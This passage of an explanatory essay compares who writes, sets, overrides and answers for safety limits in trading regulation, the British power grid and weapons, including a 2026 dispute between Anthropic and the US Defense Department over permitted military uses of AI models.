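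The CFTC withdrew the proposal in 2020 and adopted three principles for futures exchanges instead. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions from electronic trading. It must apply pre-trade risk controls to all electronic orders. It must promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions.

The two approaches differ less on authority than their names imply, because even the abandoned regulation would have let firms and exchanges choose the levels of their limits. The dispute was over who must have which controls and who may inspect them. Principles adapt more easily when technology changes, but an exchange may be able to satisfy them with whatever controls it already has. They are also harder to enforce than a fixed number, which anyone can check an order against, because the CFTC has to argue about what was reasonable.

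India's regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), did fix a number. In October 2012, a broker's erroneous orders caused a sudden crash on the National Stock Exchange. That December, SEBI told exchanges to reject any order in the normal market worth more than 100 million rupees, then about $1.8 million. A programmer can code this rule without asking anyone what it means:

```
accept an order only if its value is at most 100 million rupees
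```

A regulator's limit is public and the same for every firm. A firm cannot raise it in a crisis and then fail to review it, as Citigroup did with one of its own thresholds. The Indian limit would also have stopped an order of average size in Citigroup's mistaken basket.

But one limit cannot suit every firm. An order for 100 million rupees may be routine for a large fund and ruinous for a small broker. A limit per order also leaves the total value of a firm's orders uncapped. It makes sense for the regulator to set a ceiling that protects the market, and for each firm to set lower limits that protect itself.

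### Weapons: authority that may only narrow

Authority over the use of force runs down a chain. International law sets the outer limits, a government decides what its forces may do within them, and commanders turn that policy into orders. A commander can normally make the rules stricter for the units below but cannot make them more permissive. If each level's rules define a set of permitted actions, the requirement is:

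```
permitted by the commander  ⊆  permitted by the government  ⊆  permitted by law
```

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. If both levels write their rules with the same predicates, a computer can search for an action that the commander permits and the government forbids. This check would be especially useful for a multinational force whose governments have given it different rules.

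The check has a weakness because a predicate's meaning can change while the rule stays the same. Suppose the rule permits fire on an "identified hostile vessel", and an engineer lowers the certainty required for identification from 95 to 90 percent. The weapon may now fire at more vessels, although no government or commander has changed the rule. Like NESO's rule about breakdowns within 24 hours, the threshold determines how much risk other people face, even though it looks like a setting. Engineers should therefore need the same permission to change the threshold as to change the rule.

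States can catch this problem when they review the legality of new weapons. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires each state that has joined the protocol to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons, and no outside body has to approve the result. The United States has not joined the protocol but carries out legal reviews under its own policy. A review before purchase may not be enough for a weapon whose software changes later, so a state has to decide which updates require a new review.

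The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field. The directive doesn't set a fixed test for "appropriate", so officials can treat a missile-defence system differently from an armed drone. An engineer therefore cannot derive a specification from the directive alone and has to get one from the officials who approve the weapon.

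An international treaty could define some of these terms for every country that joined it. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They decide by consensus there, so a single government can block a definition that all the others accept.

### When a supplier sets limits

A company that supplies an AI model can also restrict what a military does with it. In February 2026, such restrictions led to a public dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department. Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of people in the United States or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. The department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose.

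Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that the law has not kept up with the surveillance that AI makes possible. The department replied that the law already sets the limits and that a private company should not decide what the armed forces may do. It also said it did not intend to use the models in the two ways Anthropic feared.

President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department designated the company a risk to its supply chain. Anthropic sued in March. In the first rulings, a federal judge in California suspended the measures that month, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a related designation.

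The two sides were partly answering different questions. A supplier is well placed to judge whether its product is reliable enough for a task, and engineers routinely state the conditions under which a component is safe to use. A specification records these conditions as assumptions. The department is right that a supplier has no mandate to write a country's rules of engagement. But a contract for "any lawful use" is not a specification, since the law of armed conflict depends on words such as "proportionate". Someone in the government would still have to say what the system may do and accept responsibility if it proves unreliable.

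### Who may override the rule, and who answers for a breach

| | British power grid | Trading in the US and EU | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rule | The industry panel and Ofgem maintain the Standard; NESO writes the risk report | Regulators | Governments, within international law; military staff draft the details |
| Who sets the number | NESO proposes and Ofgem approves; NESO chooses many of the inputs | Mostly the firm, with further limits from exchanges | Governments and commanders for areas, weapons and acceptable harm; possibly engineers for certainty thresholds |
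| Who may override it | NESO may add protection when risks are unusually high | Under RTS 6, a designated person, for one trade, after risk managers have verified it | The commander who holds the power to approve a retained measure |
| Who answers for a breach | NESO, to Ofgem | The firm, to its regulator | The state, and individual commanders and soldiers |

Grid and trading overrides work in opposite directions. NESO may depart from its normal criteria to make the grid safer. Bell explains that the Standard lets the operator spend more on protection in periods of major risk, such as when faults are much more likely than usual. A trading override lets through an order that the filter has blocked, so it needs stricter control. A specification should treat the two separately, for example by letting any operator tighten a limit but requiring a second person's approval to loosen it.

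Before anyone can answer for a breach, someone has to establish that it happened. After the heatwave of June 2026, Ofgem, in its *Review and investigation of energy system operation during extreme heat*, used powers in NESO's licence to commission NESO itself to analyse whether anyone had broken the security rules. Turver, a persistent critic of NESO, initially described this as an organisation marking its own homework, though he added that Ofgem seemed to have taken charge. NESO would be hard to exclude because it has the data and the engineers, but someone else has to be able to check its simulations.

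Eversheds Sutherland's separate inquiry covered whistleblowers' allegations about decisions and record-keeping in the control room. A panel of three, including a director-general of Ofgem, received its material first. According to UA.News' *Investigation finds cultural and control problems at Britain's Neso*, which relays *The Guardian*, the lawyers did not substantiate a claim that managers had urged engineers to leave no written records, but found that employees felt their complaints received too little attention because NESO wanted to preserve its relations with the government and regulators. If so, people who could see the risk had trouble getting the attention of those with the authority to change it.

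Better records of the specification itself would help with part of this. An engineer could store the origin of every number that affects other people's risk, as Arkin's ethical governor does for its rules. For one of the assumptions behind Britain's inertia policy, the record might read:

```
value:         once in 30 years
meaning:       assumed rate of the largest simultaneous loss
evidence:      six years of data, which imply once in 272 years
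chosen by:     NESO, to be cautious
approved by:   Ofgem, 28 May 2026, as part of the whole policy
affects:       customers' bills and the estimated risk of power cuts
```

An investigator could then see who chose the number and who accepted it. A regulator could search the specification for values that affect the public but have no "approved by" entry.
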